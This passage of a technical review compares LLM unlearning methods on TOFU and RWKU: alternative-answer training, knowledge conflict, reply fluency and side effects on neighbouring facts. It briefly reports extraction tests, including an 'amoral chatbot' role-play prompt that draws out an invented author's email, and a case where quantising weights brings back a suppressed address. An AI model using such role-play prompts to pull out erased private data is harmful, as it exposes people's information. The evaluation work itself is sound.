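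AltPO's advantage over NPO depends on the settings. The researchers chose the settings for the scores above without considering activations. When they also used the activation score to choose settings, NPO's score rose by 0.20 to about 0.82 and AltPO's by 0.02 to about 0.83. With suitable settings, suppression seems to remove the old answer from the activations about as well as training on alternatives does.

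The study also supports the suspicion that AltPO's privacy score of 0.06 in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues was due to the choice of settings. When Lee, Kim and Jo chose settings with membership inference attacks in mind, AltPO scored 0.95 on a similar measure, the highest of the eight methods.

A score of 0.82 is the best evidence so far that AltPO does more than change a model's outputs. But the researchers used a small model and one alternative answer per question, and the method detects only knowledge that appears in the activations when the model processes these particular sentences. They also tested only TOFU, so the result applies to freshly fine-tuned facts, the kind that Deeb and Roger found hardest to recover after training on incorrect answers.

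## How many alternatives are needed, and must they agree?

AltPO trains on five alternative answers to each question, and the five usually contradict one another, as they did about the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Mekala and colleagues consider this variety a strength. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues argued that such contradictions make alternative-answer training more damaging, and that the false answers should agree. Both groups support their positions with experiments.

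### The case for variety

A model trained on a single alternative can learn it as a new fact. If that alternative makes Hsiao's father a florist, the model may reply "florist" as confidently as it used to reply "civil engineer". With several alternatives, no single falsehood should dominate. Mekala and colleagues also hoped that the model's uncertainty would show in its probabilities, so that other software could filter out doubtful replies.

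The table shows results for AltPO with different numbers of alternatives on the 10% split of TOFU. It includes self-confidence, which is the probability a model gives to its own replies to forget-set questions, and the approximate gap D between the truth ratios of the unlearned and retain-only models.

| Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Gap D | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.094 | 0.87 |
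| 2 | 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.050 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.65 |
| Retain-only model | 1.0 | 0 | 0.89 |

All four versions passed the 0.05 threshold, though the one with a single alternative only just did. Model utility was 0.62 or 0.63 in each. Going from one alternative to five narrowed the gap by 0.044, equivalent to about 18 of the 400 questions.

Self-confidence falls steadily as alternatives are added, as intended. If it is a per-token average, like TOFU's other probabilities, the differences compound over a sentence, so a 20-token reply would have a probability of about 6% with one alternative and 0.02% with ten.

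But the retain-only model, which is the usual standard for unlearning, is the most confident, at 0.89, and the model trained on one alternative comes closest to it. Low confidence may be desirable because it makes false replies easier to catch, but it takes the model further from that standard.

The effect of variety on forget quality also depends on which model writes the alternatives. When the base model, which had not been trained on TOFU, wrote one alternative per question, forget quality was 0.44, compared with 0.06 for a single self-written alternative. Changing the writer closed about three quarters as much of the gap as adding four more self-written alternatives did. With five alternatives from the base model, forget quality was 0.71, and the gap was only 0.011 smaller than with one. More alternatives may help because a single poor one, such as one that repeats a true detail, does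 less harm when there are four others.

Adding alternatives helped more when Mekala and colleagues replaced AltPO's fading penalty with an unlimited one. With the unlimited penalty, going from one alternative to five raised forget quality from about 0.00001 to 0.14 and model utility from 0.55 to 0.61.

In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a second test of this kind with a different method. They had GPT-4 write several "inverted facts" for each answer, chose those that the model already reproduced most or least readily, and trained on them with ordinary NLL. They used no retain set and no penalty on the old answer. They favor contradictory facts because, they argue, a model strongly believes the original fact, and many incompatible versions make it less certain and lead it to drop that belief.

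Increasing the number of inverted facts from one to seven on the 5% split steadily reduced model utility in both models tested. Forget quality showed no consistent trend, and the best number of facts depended on the model and on how the facts were chosen. These results give little support to the idea that more contradiction leads to more forgetting. Utility may have fallen because the method has no retain term, since AltPO has one and lost no utility even with ten alternatives.

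The *MEOW* results also complicate the finding that training on false answers must be combined with a penalty on the original answer. On the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, Gu and colleagues reached a forget quality of 0.63 without a penalty, while the same kind of loss failed badly in tests by Mekala and colleagues. However, utility fell from 0.62 to 0.51, so general damage to the model may explain part of the forget quality score. Some of GPT-4's inverted facts may also have matched TOFU's perturbed answers, which would inflate the score.

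### Why might ten do worse than five?

The fall in AltPO's forget quality from 0.74 to 0.25 corresponds to a gap that is wider by only about nine questions in 400. Some of the fall may be chance, since forget quality also varied between runs with five alternatives. Mekala and colleagues do not report how much it varied between runs with ten, and they do not explain the fall, so the explanations below are conjecture.

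One possibility is the training schedule. To keep computation constant, Mekala and colleagues divide ten passes by the number of alternatives. If they followed this rule throughout, the four runs differed in more than variety:

| Alternatives per question | Passes over each alternative | Pushes against the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With ten alternatives, the model may have trained too little. It sees each alternative only once, and the learning rate rises gradually during the first pass, so the rate would reach its full value only at the end of this run.

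Another possibility is that ten alternatives spread the model's probability too evenly. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* offers some evidence for this from a related method. To forget a person, the researchers replace the name in a text with someone else's and record which next words the original model predicts. They treat each replacement name as a "parallel universe" in which the person has a different life, and average the predictions over up to 20 names:

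target = (1/N) · Σ p(next word | universe i).

The unlearned model is trained to match this average. On real but little-known people, with 30 runs for each N, larger N led to fewer invented answers and more stable results. The averaged predictions were so flat that the model gave replies such as "I don't know" without any training on refusals. On TOFU, however, a single universe better matched the retain-only model, whose probabilities are much more uneven. The best N therefore depends on whether the developer wants a model that admits ignorance or one that resembles the retain-only model.

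AltPO's self-confidence scores fit this second explanation better. The model's score started at 0.99 and should have stayed near there if the model had barely trained, but the run with ten alternatives ended furthest from that value. Still, a model trained on each alternative only once might lose confidence in the old answer without becoming confident in any of the new ones. Training for two passes over the ten alternatives would help to separate the explanations, but it would take twice as much training.

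### How much variety do five samples contain?

With ordinary NLL, it is possible to calculate how the model would ideally divide its probability. Let fᵢ be the share of the training examples for a question that contain alternative aᵢ. The average loss is

L = −Σ fᵢ log p(aᵢ | x),

and it is lowest when p(aᵢ | x) = fᵢ for every alternative. For five different answers, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/5 and the old answer zero. With only one alternative, the ideal model is certain of it, which is exactly the confident falsehood that variety should prevent.

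Duplicates make the division uneven. In the published sample for Hsiao's parents, two of the five alternatives are identical, so the ideal probabilities are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ = −0.4 ln 0.4 − 3 · 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 1.33.

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Five different alternatives have an entropy of 1.61 and an effective number of 5. The sample has an effective number of e^1.33, or about 3.8, which is less than its four distinct answers because their weights are uneven.

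Drawing more samples has limited benefit, because a model that gives a few invented occupations high probability will keep repeating them. Ten samples might contain little more variety than five. A developer could remove duplicates and draw replacements, which would restore an even division among the occupations with little extra work.

This ideal division does not apply to AltPO, because its DPO loss has no fixed optimum. The loss for each pair depends only on the margin, so it approaches zero as the old answer's probability does, whether the five alternatives have 20% each or one has 96% and the others 1% each. In the second case, the 96% alternative is only about 4.6 nats above the others. Once the old answer's log-probability has fallen by 100 nats, the loss is close to zero for all five, and further training does little to even them out.

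The result of AltPO therefore depends on how likely each alternative was before training, how often it appears and when training stops. An alternative that appears twice initially gets twice the push, but it may not end up with twice the probability.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that no practical number of false answers is enough. They define unlearning as making the entropy of the model's answer about the same as if it had never trained on the fact. False answers move probability from the true answer to a limited set of distractors, so they expect the entropy to stay too low. The model can also still give the true answer when a question rules out the distractors. They suggest that with unlimited false answers, it would be easier for a model to drop the fact than to memorise every alternative, but an open question has far too many possible answers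 to train on them all.

The researchers tested the argument on real people from Wikipedia. They trained one model on passages about other people, with the names changed to those of the people to forget. For another, they generated 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions per person and trained the model to give every option the same probability. This is the extreme case of variety, because each training step favours all the options equally. The test questions had five options, including the true answer and one falsehood from the training passages. The effective numbers here come from the average entropy.

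| Model | Correct answers | Entropy | Effective number | Probability of the trained falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74% | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Trained on false passages | 37% | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Trained toward equal options | 19% | 1.61 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

Random guessing would get 20% right. The model trained on false passages did much better. It also favoured the falsehood it had learned, which could give an outsider a clue about what the developer had used. The model trained toward equal options was at chance on both measures.

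Training on false passages also made the model answer yes to every yes-or-no question that Sun and colleagues asked about the people to forget, such as whether the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Geneva. The tendency to answer yes grew with the number of false passages. The model had apparently learned to accept any claim that named one of these people.

These results are evidence against training on false text alone, but they are not conclusive for AltPO, which also penalizes the old answer. The definition is also questionable, because Sun and colleagues expect a model without the knowledge to be uncertain or decline to answer, whereas TOFU's retain-only model answers with high confidence. On TOFU, a model that spreads its answers perfectly evenly could be more uncertain than one that never learned the facts.

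### The case for agreement

Ye and colleagues call inconsistency among the false training examples knowledge conflict, and distinguish two forms:

- **Explicit conflict** occurs when two examples contain claims that cannot both be true. One passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo.
- **Implicit conflict** occurs when no two claims contradict each other directly but all of them together break some rule. If a developer invents a new father and a new grandfather for King separately, their ages or surnames may make the family impossible.

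AltPO's alternatives conflict explicitly whenever they give different answers to the same question. Implicit conflicts are harder to find because they can involve several examples that each look plausible. They are also likely to become more common as the number of facts about a person grows.

To see whether conflict affects training, Ye and colleagues compared the gradients of different training examples. For two examples with gradients g and g′, the similarity is

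cos(g, g′) = (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖).

A similarity of 1 means both examples push the weights in the same direction. At 0 the pushes are unrelated, and below 0 a small training step that improves the model on one example makes it worse on the other. The researchers measured this for passages about the same person, using Llama-3-8B and training only a small set of added weights. Similarity was negative for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages and nearly half of pairs of false ones.

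The finding that nearly half of the similarities were negative is limited evidence of conflict. Two unrelated gradients in a large network usually have a similarity close to zero, and about half of such pairs fall slightly below zero by chance. The similarities between the false passages were centred around zero, as they would be if the passages were unrelated. The test shows clearly that the false passages do not reinforce one another, but less clearly that they cancel each other out.

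The comparison with true passages may also be unfair. The added weights start in a state where the measurement doesn't work, so Ye and colleagues first trained the model for 100 steps on other false passages. True passages might then have agreed partly because they all pushed the model back toward what it had learned before those 100 steps.

### Building a consistent false life

Ye and colleagues then produced false passages that agree, in three stages:

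1. **Extract the facts.** List the person's attributes, such as date and place of birth, education and family.
2. **Replace them together.** Have a language model invent a false value for each attribute, with instructions to keep the whole profile consistent. If the new birthplace is Beijing, for example, the new country must be China.
3. **Write and check passages.** Generate 500 different passages from this one profile. A program searches each for the expected values, and any passage that fails is replaced with a new one.

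The passages had an average gradient similarity of 0.694, and almost no pair had a negative similarity. False training text can therefore push the weights in a shared direction, so falsehood does not itself cause the disagreement. The similarity is probably high partly because all 500 passages describe the same few attributes. The program also checks only the values in the profile, so passages could still contradict each other about something the profile leaves out.

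In the main experiment, they mixed these passages with the original inconsistent ones in different proportions and trained Llama-3-8B on each mixture with plain NLL. Before unlearning, the model answered about 92% of the questions correctly on each set, forget and retain. TriviaQA is a separate test of trivia questions.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | TriviaQA |
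|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 |

Forget-set accuracy stayed near 0.5 until every passage was consistent, then dropped to 0.376. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting examples spoils the training. But full consistency did not protect other knowledge. Retain-set accuracy was about the same as with no consistent passages and lower than with 90% consistent passages, and the TriviaQA score also fell. Full consistency seems to have increased forgetting while doing the same amount of damage to other knowledge.

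Cancelling gradients do not easily explain the sudden change at the end. If each passage is equally likely to be paired with any other, the share of pairs that include an inconsistent passage falls from 100% to 75% when half the passages are consistent, and to 19% when nine tenths are. Forgetting should have improved gradually as this share fell, but it did not improve at all before the end.

The evidence is also thin because Ye and colleagues ran each proportion only once, with one random seed. In their main comparison of methods, training the same model on false text left forget-set accuracy at 0.624, but the run here with no consistent passages ended at 0.488. That difference of 0.136 is as large as the drop between 90% and 100%. It probably comes from different training settings, but it shows that factors other than consistency can easily change this score.

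### Do the two findings contradict each other?

Mekala and colleagues found that several contradictory answers worked better than one, and Ye and colleagues found that contradictory passages worked worse than consistent ones. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Number of alternatives | Share of consistent passages |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Mekala and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
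| Loss | AltPO, with a penalty on the old answer | NLL on false text only |
| Training text | Short answers to questions | Passages about a person |
| People to forget | Invented authors, learned in fine-tuning | Public figures, learned in pretraining |
| Score | Similarity to a retain-only model | Share of correct answers |

Even with one alternative per question, the AltPO training set probably contained contradictions. TOFU has one question about the occupation of Hsiao's father and another about the occupations of both her parents. AltPO generates the alternatives for each question separately, so the father could be a florist in one answer and a dentist in the other. The findings are compatible because using five alternatives adds more contradictions, while Ye and colleagues saw a benefit only after removing all of them.

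The difference in scores could produce opposite results even if the old answer became equally improbable in both experiments. Suppose training on false text lowers the true answer's probability to 0.3. If the false examples agree, a single false answer can take the remaining 0.7, and the model gives that as its reply. If the examples are split equally among five false answers, each answer gets 0.14, so the true answer is still the most likely. An accuracy test would count the fact as forgotten in the first case and remembered in the second. This may partly explain why agreement helped on RWKU, but it can't be the whole explanation. With these numbers, the leading false answer would overtake the true one once about 43% of the examples agreed, not after 90%.

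AltPO's penalty should make contradictions less harmful. It lowers the old answer's probability directly, so no single alternative has to overtake it, and it gives conflicting examples a shared push against the old answer. Suppose the gradients for two alternatives and the old answer all have length 1 and are unrelated to one another. The similarity between the two training examples' gradients is then 0 under NLL, but the shared push raises it to 0.5 under AltPO. If the alternatives' own gradients had a similarity of −0.5, the similarity under AltPO would still be 0.25. These numbers are idealised, and neither group measured gradient similarity for AltPO. But in the tests by Ye and colleagues, AltPO did less damage for the amount it forgot than the other alternative-answer methods, despite its contradictory answers.

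A single experiment on TOFU could decide the matter, because its 20 linked questions per author leave plenty of room for contradictions and it has a retain-only model. A researcher would prepare three sets of alternatives, each with five answers per question:

- **Independent answers:** five alternatives written separately for each question, as AltPO does now.
- **One false biography:** a single consistent invented life for each author, with its answer to each question worded in five ways.
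- **Five false biographies:** five invented lives, each consistent in itself, with one answer taken from each.

The researcher would train on each set with AltPO and with plain NLL, using the same number of updates and several random seeds, and measure forget quality, accuracy and retained knowledge. If one biography gave the best results with both losses, agreement would matter more than variety, and AltPO's gain from five alternatives might have come from varied wording. If it did best only with NLL, contradictions would be tolerable because of AltPO's penalty. The five biographies contradict one another as much as the independent answers do, but each one is internally consistent. If they did better than the independent answers, a developer could keep the variety and would only need to avoid contradictions within each biography.

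## How well does the model write about forgotten subjects afterwards?

Alternative answers give the model something sensible to say about a forgotten author, whether or not they agree with one another. Other methods can leave it unable to answer coherently. Mekala and colleagues print these replies from models that had gone through unlearning on TOFU, where GradDiff is gradient ascent with retain-set training:

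| Method | Subject of the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Hina Ameen's main genre | "Hina Ameen primarily writes in the genre of Ameen. The primary genre" |
| GradDiff | Full name of an author born in Baghdad in 1934 | "The full name of the, is Jad Ambro Liter Liter Liter" |
| NPO | Profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father | "bHs she San's his el friend/li/g the link' link's" |
| Refusal training | Profession of Elvin Mammadov's father | "hh alloof. hopefully." |

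The GradDiff reply is broken, but it still gives away part of the answer, because the author's name is Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary.

A less obvious failure is a fluent reply about the wrong person. In two invented examples from Mekala and colleagues, a question about Mohit Khasran gets an answer about "Mohit Khasranav", and Barry Clark becomes "Barry Clarkess".

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReLearn* how suppression can produce gibberish. Training lowers the probability of the most likely next token, then of the token that replaces it, and so on until random tokens hold most of the probability. When asked how fans could contact Priya Gupta, an invented author, models trained with gradient ascent and NPO repeated the word "at".

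### Why broken replies matter

TOFU's retain-only model writes fluently about the forgotten authors even though it was never trained on them. A model that produces gibberish about them has therefore lost some general ability along with the facts. TOFU's two main scores can miss this loss, because forget quality is computed on fixed sentences rather than the model's own replies, and model utility covers only subjects outside the forget set. On the 10% split, NPO passed on forget quality and kept its full model utility while producing replies like the one above.

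Broken replies can also harm privacy. If a model writes fluently about 180 authors and produces gibberish about Hsiao, a user can infer that a developer removed its knowledge of her. For a real person, this could reveal that they had asked for their data to be erased. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy.

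Unlearning may be detectable even when a model's replies are fluent. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize unlearned models from their outputs. It was over 90% accurate even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

Gibberish can also hide a fact the model still has. Xu and colleagues asked a model trained with gradient ascent to complete a sentence about where Sven Eriksson, another invented person, lives. It repeated "at" 128 times. After they stored the model's weights in a less precise number format, it gave his street address in Stockholm.

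### Three measures of the replies

Mekala and colleagues added three measures of what the model writes when asked about the forgotten authors:

- **Forget utility** is the share of replies that an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, accepts. The judge gives each reply a 1 if it is coherent and consistent with the question, and a 0 otherwise. An altered name scores 0 and a coherent refusal scores 1.
- **Text cleanness** is the probability, according to a small classifier, that a reply isn't gibberish. The researchers report the average over all replies.
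- **Cleanness indistinguishability** compares the cleanness scores of the unlearned and retain-only models, using the same statistical test and 0.05 threshold as forget quality.

Neither forget utility nor text cleanness measures whether the model has forgotten anything. A model that outputs the true answers can still score perfectly on forget utility. Text cleanness takes less compute than forget utility, but its classifier isn't given the question, so it can't detect an altered name.

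The researchers also tried to detect nonsense using another model's perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. This failed because repetitive text, such as "Liter" repeated many times, is very predictable.

### AltPO's results

The table shows averages over three runs on the 10% split with Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Forget utility | Text cleanness | Cleanness indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
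| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Retain-only | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| GradDiff | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| NPO | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Refusal training | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| AltPO | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

AltPO is the only unlearning method here that passes the indistinguishability test, and its replies are about as clean as the retain-only model's. Gradient ascent has higher forget utility but fails on forget quality and loses almost half its model utility. On the 5% split, its forget utility is only about 0.15.

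A model can get a low indistinguishability score even when its replies are fluent, as the model before unlearning does when it fails the test. With 400 questions, a gap of about 0.15 between the two distributions of cleanness scores is enough to produce that model's p-value. The score is therefore best read alongside average cleanness, which shows whether the text is bad.

The judge rejected 56 of AltPO's 400 replies (14%). Mekala and colleagues report that AltPO never produced nonsense but occasionally changed a name slightly. The clean text is consistent with these name changes causing the rejections. The retain-only model's perfect score suggests that it copies names correctly from the question, so an altered name could be another sign of unlearning.

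AltPO's loss may cause the changes. The true answer about Hsiao's parents begins "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa", and one alternative begins "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa". Training can make her name less likely after "The parents of" and more likely after "The father of". The two effects cancel only when both answers have the same words before the name. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a developer could test it by giving every alternative the same opening as the true answer.

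Results on the 1% split show why it helps to have more than one measure:

| Method | Forget utility | Text cleanness | Cleanness indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Refusal training | 1.00 | 0.95 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| AltPO | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

All three methods produced clean text. The judge still rejected about a third of NPO's replies, presumably because they didn't fit the question. The judge accepted every reply from the refusal-trained model, but the classifier's scores easily distinguished that model from the retain-only model. AltPO passed the test, but its forget utility varied by 0.20 between runs.

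On Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO did not match the retain-only model. Its cleanness indistinguishability on the 10% split was 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, far below the threshold and below the starting model's 9.1 × 10⁻⁴. Its average cleanness was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the retain-only model. As on Llama-2-7B, AltPO did better than NPO and refusal training, whose cleanness was below 0.5. Its close match with the retain-only model did not carry over, although Mekala and colleagues write that all the trends from Llama-2-7B also hold on this model. Forget utility was again 0.86.

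### Inconsistent scores for NPO

Mekala and colleagues report NPO's forget utility on the 10% split with Llama-2-7B as 0.20 in the main comparison but 0.52 in the table that compares losses. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the score varied by less than 0.01 between the three runs in the main comparison. The lower value fits their other results better, since NPO scored 0.65 on the 1% split, 0.35 on the 5% split and 0.26 on Llama-3.2-3B. AltPO is well ahead with either value, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

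Training on alternatives with ordinary NLL and no penalty on the old answer also has two values, 0.87 and 0.97. Both are far above the values with an unlimited penalty, 0.49 in one table and 0.48 in the other. Average cleanness with that penalty was only 0.50. These results support AltPO's fading penalty, which kept forget utility at 0.86 to 0.88 and achieved better forget quality.

### Does the advantage in fluency last?

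Dorna and colleagues later tested a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and did not find that AltPO writes better than NPO. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of model utility and fluency (measured as text cleanness), each taken as a share of the starting model's. NPO scored 0.99 and AltPO scored 0.95. To reach 0.99, NPO must have kept at least 98% of the starting model's fluency, whereas it kept only 77% in the original AltPO study.

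The choice of settings probably explains part of the difference. Dorna and colleagues chose settings with a score that included fluency. Mekala and colleagues chose theirs using only forget quality and model utility, so they could have selected a version of NPO that wrote gibberish about forgotten authors. But NPO also forgot less than AltPO in the later test, so its better fluency there may have come partly from gentler training.

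Fluency can also vary greatly within one method. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) rates it out of 10 on TOFU's 5% split:

| Model | Method | Probability of the old answer | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | NPO | 0.146 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimNPO | 0.105 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.017 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimNPO | 0.054 | 7.8 |

These scores, from *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), are lowest where the old answer became least likely. The difference in model size could also matter, but an experiment on a single model suggests that the strength of the training is responsible. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to SimNPO that changes how the model represents text internally. As the researchers gave this term more weight, forgetting improved quickly and then levelled off, while replies about forgotten authors became less coherent.

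A fair comparison of fluency therefore needs methods that have forgotten roughly the same amount. The original AltPO study comes close, because AltPO and NPO had similar forget quality on the 10% split. AltPO's replies were much cleaner, which is good evidence for AltPO at those settings, but better settings might have given NPO cleaner replies with the same forget quality.

### ReLearn's vague replies

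ReLearn, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, also gives the model new replies to forget-set questions. However, the replies are deliberately vague and do not contain invented facts. The method has five steps:

1. **Vary the questions.** DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, rewrites each question with different wording, added context, typing errors or a different logical angle.
2. **Write the replies.** The same model sees the question and the true answer and writes a relevant reply without names, dates, places or email addresses.
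3. **Check them.** A language model looks for private details in each reply and sends any that fail back to the second step.
4. **Add other text.** The researchers turn some replies into sentences to complete, and add an equal amount of general questions and conversation so that the model keeps its other abilities.
5. **Train.** The model learns the new text and the retain set with ordinary NLL. Another term keeps its predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model.

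One training reply to a question about the email address of Isabella Marquez, an invented person, is that she "can be reached through an electronic messaging system". AltPO would instead train the model on a different, specific address. After ReLearn training on TOFU, the model answered a question about Elvin Mammadov's contribution to fiction by praising "the individual in question" for his blend of cultural perspectives.

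A vague reply does not give the user a false address to write to. Training the model to reply vaguely also avoids teaching it to state falsehoods, which Ye and colleagues found can increase fabrication on unrelated subjects. But a vague reply gives the user almost no information. Like a refusal, it differs from the retain-only model's confident, specific answers, and an outsider could learn to recognise the evasive style.

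Vague replies can still reveal something true. The ReLearn model placed Sven Eriksson's home in "a prominent European city", which narrows down the answer. The check in the third step could also approve a reply containing a birth date or an award, because its instructions treat both as public information. TOFU, however, requires the model to forget such facts about the chosen authors.

### How well ReLearn writes

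Xu and colleagues measured writing quality with a linguistic score based on research into the language of people with Alzheimer's disease. It is a harmonic mean of three transformed measures, which simplifies to

score = 3 / (3 + P + B + 1/H).

P is perplexity. B is Brunet's index, which is lower when the vocabulary is more varied. For N words, of which V are distinct, B = N^(V^−0.165). H is Honoré's statistic, which is higher when more words appear only once. For normal replies, H is above 1,000, so 1/H is negligible and H has almost no effect.

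The word "at" repeated 128 times has a perplexity of about 1.2, which is better than the 7.4 of a proper answer from the original model. But its Brunet index is 128, compared with about 8 for the proper answer, so its linguistic score is only about 0.02.

GPT-4o also rated fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The table gives results for forgotten authors in TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent and the first version of NPO also train normally on the retain set. The second version of NPO instead keeps its predictions on that set close to the original model's.

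| Model | Linguistic score | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.11 | 4.88 | 4.32 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| NPO, first version | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| NPO, second version | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| ReLearn | 0.08 | 4.76 | 3.55 |

ReLearn's replies were nearly as fluent as the original model's, though less relevant. The linguistic score is less reliable than the ratings. The second version of NPO scored lower than the first, although GPT-4o rated the second version's text far more fluent. Both versions had average perplexities above ten million, so a few extremely improbable replies may have determined their scores.

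Three volunteers also rated replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them:

| Model | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | 4.72 | 4.90 |

The volunteers' ratings confirm that ReLearn writes much better than these versions of gradient ascent and NPO, though it forgets slightly less. The ratings don't show whether ReLearn writes better than AltPO, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

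ReLearn's loss also has no penalty on the old answer, and its forgetting scores depend only on the model's replies. On TOFU, 81% of the model's replies either left out most of the true answer's key details or contradicted it. The model could still assign the old answer a fairly high probability, as happened after other training without a penalty.

Xu and colleagues tried to draw out the forgotten details by asking about invented people's private information, using a prompt that told the model to play an amoral chatbot. The measured rate of forgetting fell by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, but rose by 6.9% for ReLearn. With this prompt, the NPO model gave Priya Gupta's full email address, while the ReLearn model answered only that fans could use her official email channel.

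## What happens to neighbouring facts and to truthfulness elsewhere?

A model trained to give a made-up father for Hsiao Yun-Hwa should still name other people's fathers correctly, and it should not start giving made-up answers about sport or chemistry. On TOFU, AltPO seems to meet this standard, since it left Llama-2-7B's model utility unchanged, but results have been much worse in tests involving real people.

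### RWKU's questions about real people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used the 200 famous people whose Wikipedia pages had the most traffic, including Stephen King, Taylor Swift and Warren Buffett. GPT-4 wrote questions from Wikipedia text, and the researchers kept those that Llama-3-8B could answer and checked them by hand.

| Type of question | Number | Example for Stephen King |
|---|---|---|
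| Fill in the blank | 3,268 | The town in Maine where he was born |
| Direct question | 2,879 | The pseudonym he has published under |
| Adversarial question | 6,984 | His home state, asked in Spanish |
| Neighbouring knowledge | 11,379 | The actor who plays Jack Torrance in *The Shining* |

The neighbours are people, works and organisations that the target's Wikipedia page links to. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the film's stars. The score is again the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

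The two kinds of knowledge are not always easy to separate. One published neighbour question asks for a missing word in the title of the King novella behind *The Shawshank Redemption*. A model that had forgotten King's books might reasonably miss it, so a wrong answer measured as damage may be proper forgetting. Two of the sample questions about King have the answer "William Golding", because Golding's *Lord of the Flies* influenced him. A model that had never heard of King could still know who wrote that novel, so a wrong answer measured as forgetting may be damage to other knowledge.

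### The counterfactual baseline

RWKU supplies no text to forget and no text to keep. Jin and colleagues argue that a developer often could not find every document about a person, that feeding private text back to a model risks another leak, and that a small retain set may not represent the original training data. Their baseline has the model write its own training text:

1. Tell the model that it knows the person very well, and ask for a short biography. This becomes the rejected text.
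2. Tell the model that it does not know the person at all, and ask it to make up a short biography. This becomes the preferred text.
3. Train on such pairs with DPO for three epochs, removing one person at a time.

Unlike AltPO, this method replaces whole biographies instead of answers to particular questions, and it has no retain term. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B when training could change all its weights, averaged over 100 people. TriviaQA consists of short-answer trivia questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

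| Model | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 65.7 | 706 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 35.9 | 64.9 | 705 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 34.9 | 64.8 | 712 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 34.9 | 65.4 | 588 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 64.1 | 726 |

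Counterfactual DPO has the best fluency score. This score is an entropy of two- and three-word sequences in replies to general instructions, so it penalises repetition but does not measure whether the text is true.

Gradient ascent and counterfactual DPO happened to produce exactly the same amount of forgetting, so their side effects can be compared directly. Gradient ascent lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 11.7 points, and counterfactual DPO lowered it by 35.5. Counterfactual DPO also halved the TriviaQA score, while gradient ascent barely changed it. Jin and colleagues explain that DPO rewards the model for fabricating facts about the target, which encourages it to fabricate elsewhere.

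The result on Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, supports only part of this. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 58.3 to 40.1, but its TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1 and its TruthfulQA score fell only from 46.4 to 45.1. The model answered few trivia questions correctly before unlearning, so its TriviaQA score had little room to fall.

With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, counterfactual DPO did less damage to neighbouring facts but was also less effective at unlearning the target facts. The neighbour score fell by only 5 points and the target score by only 10.

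### Does a retain term contain the damage?

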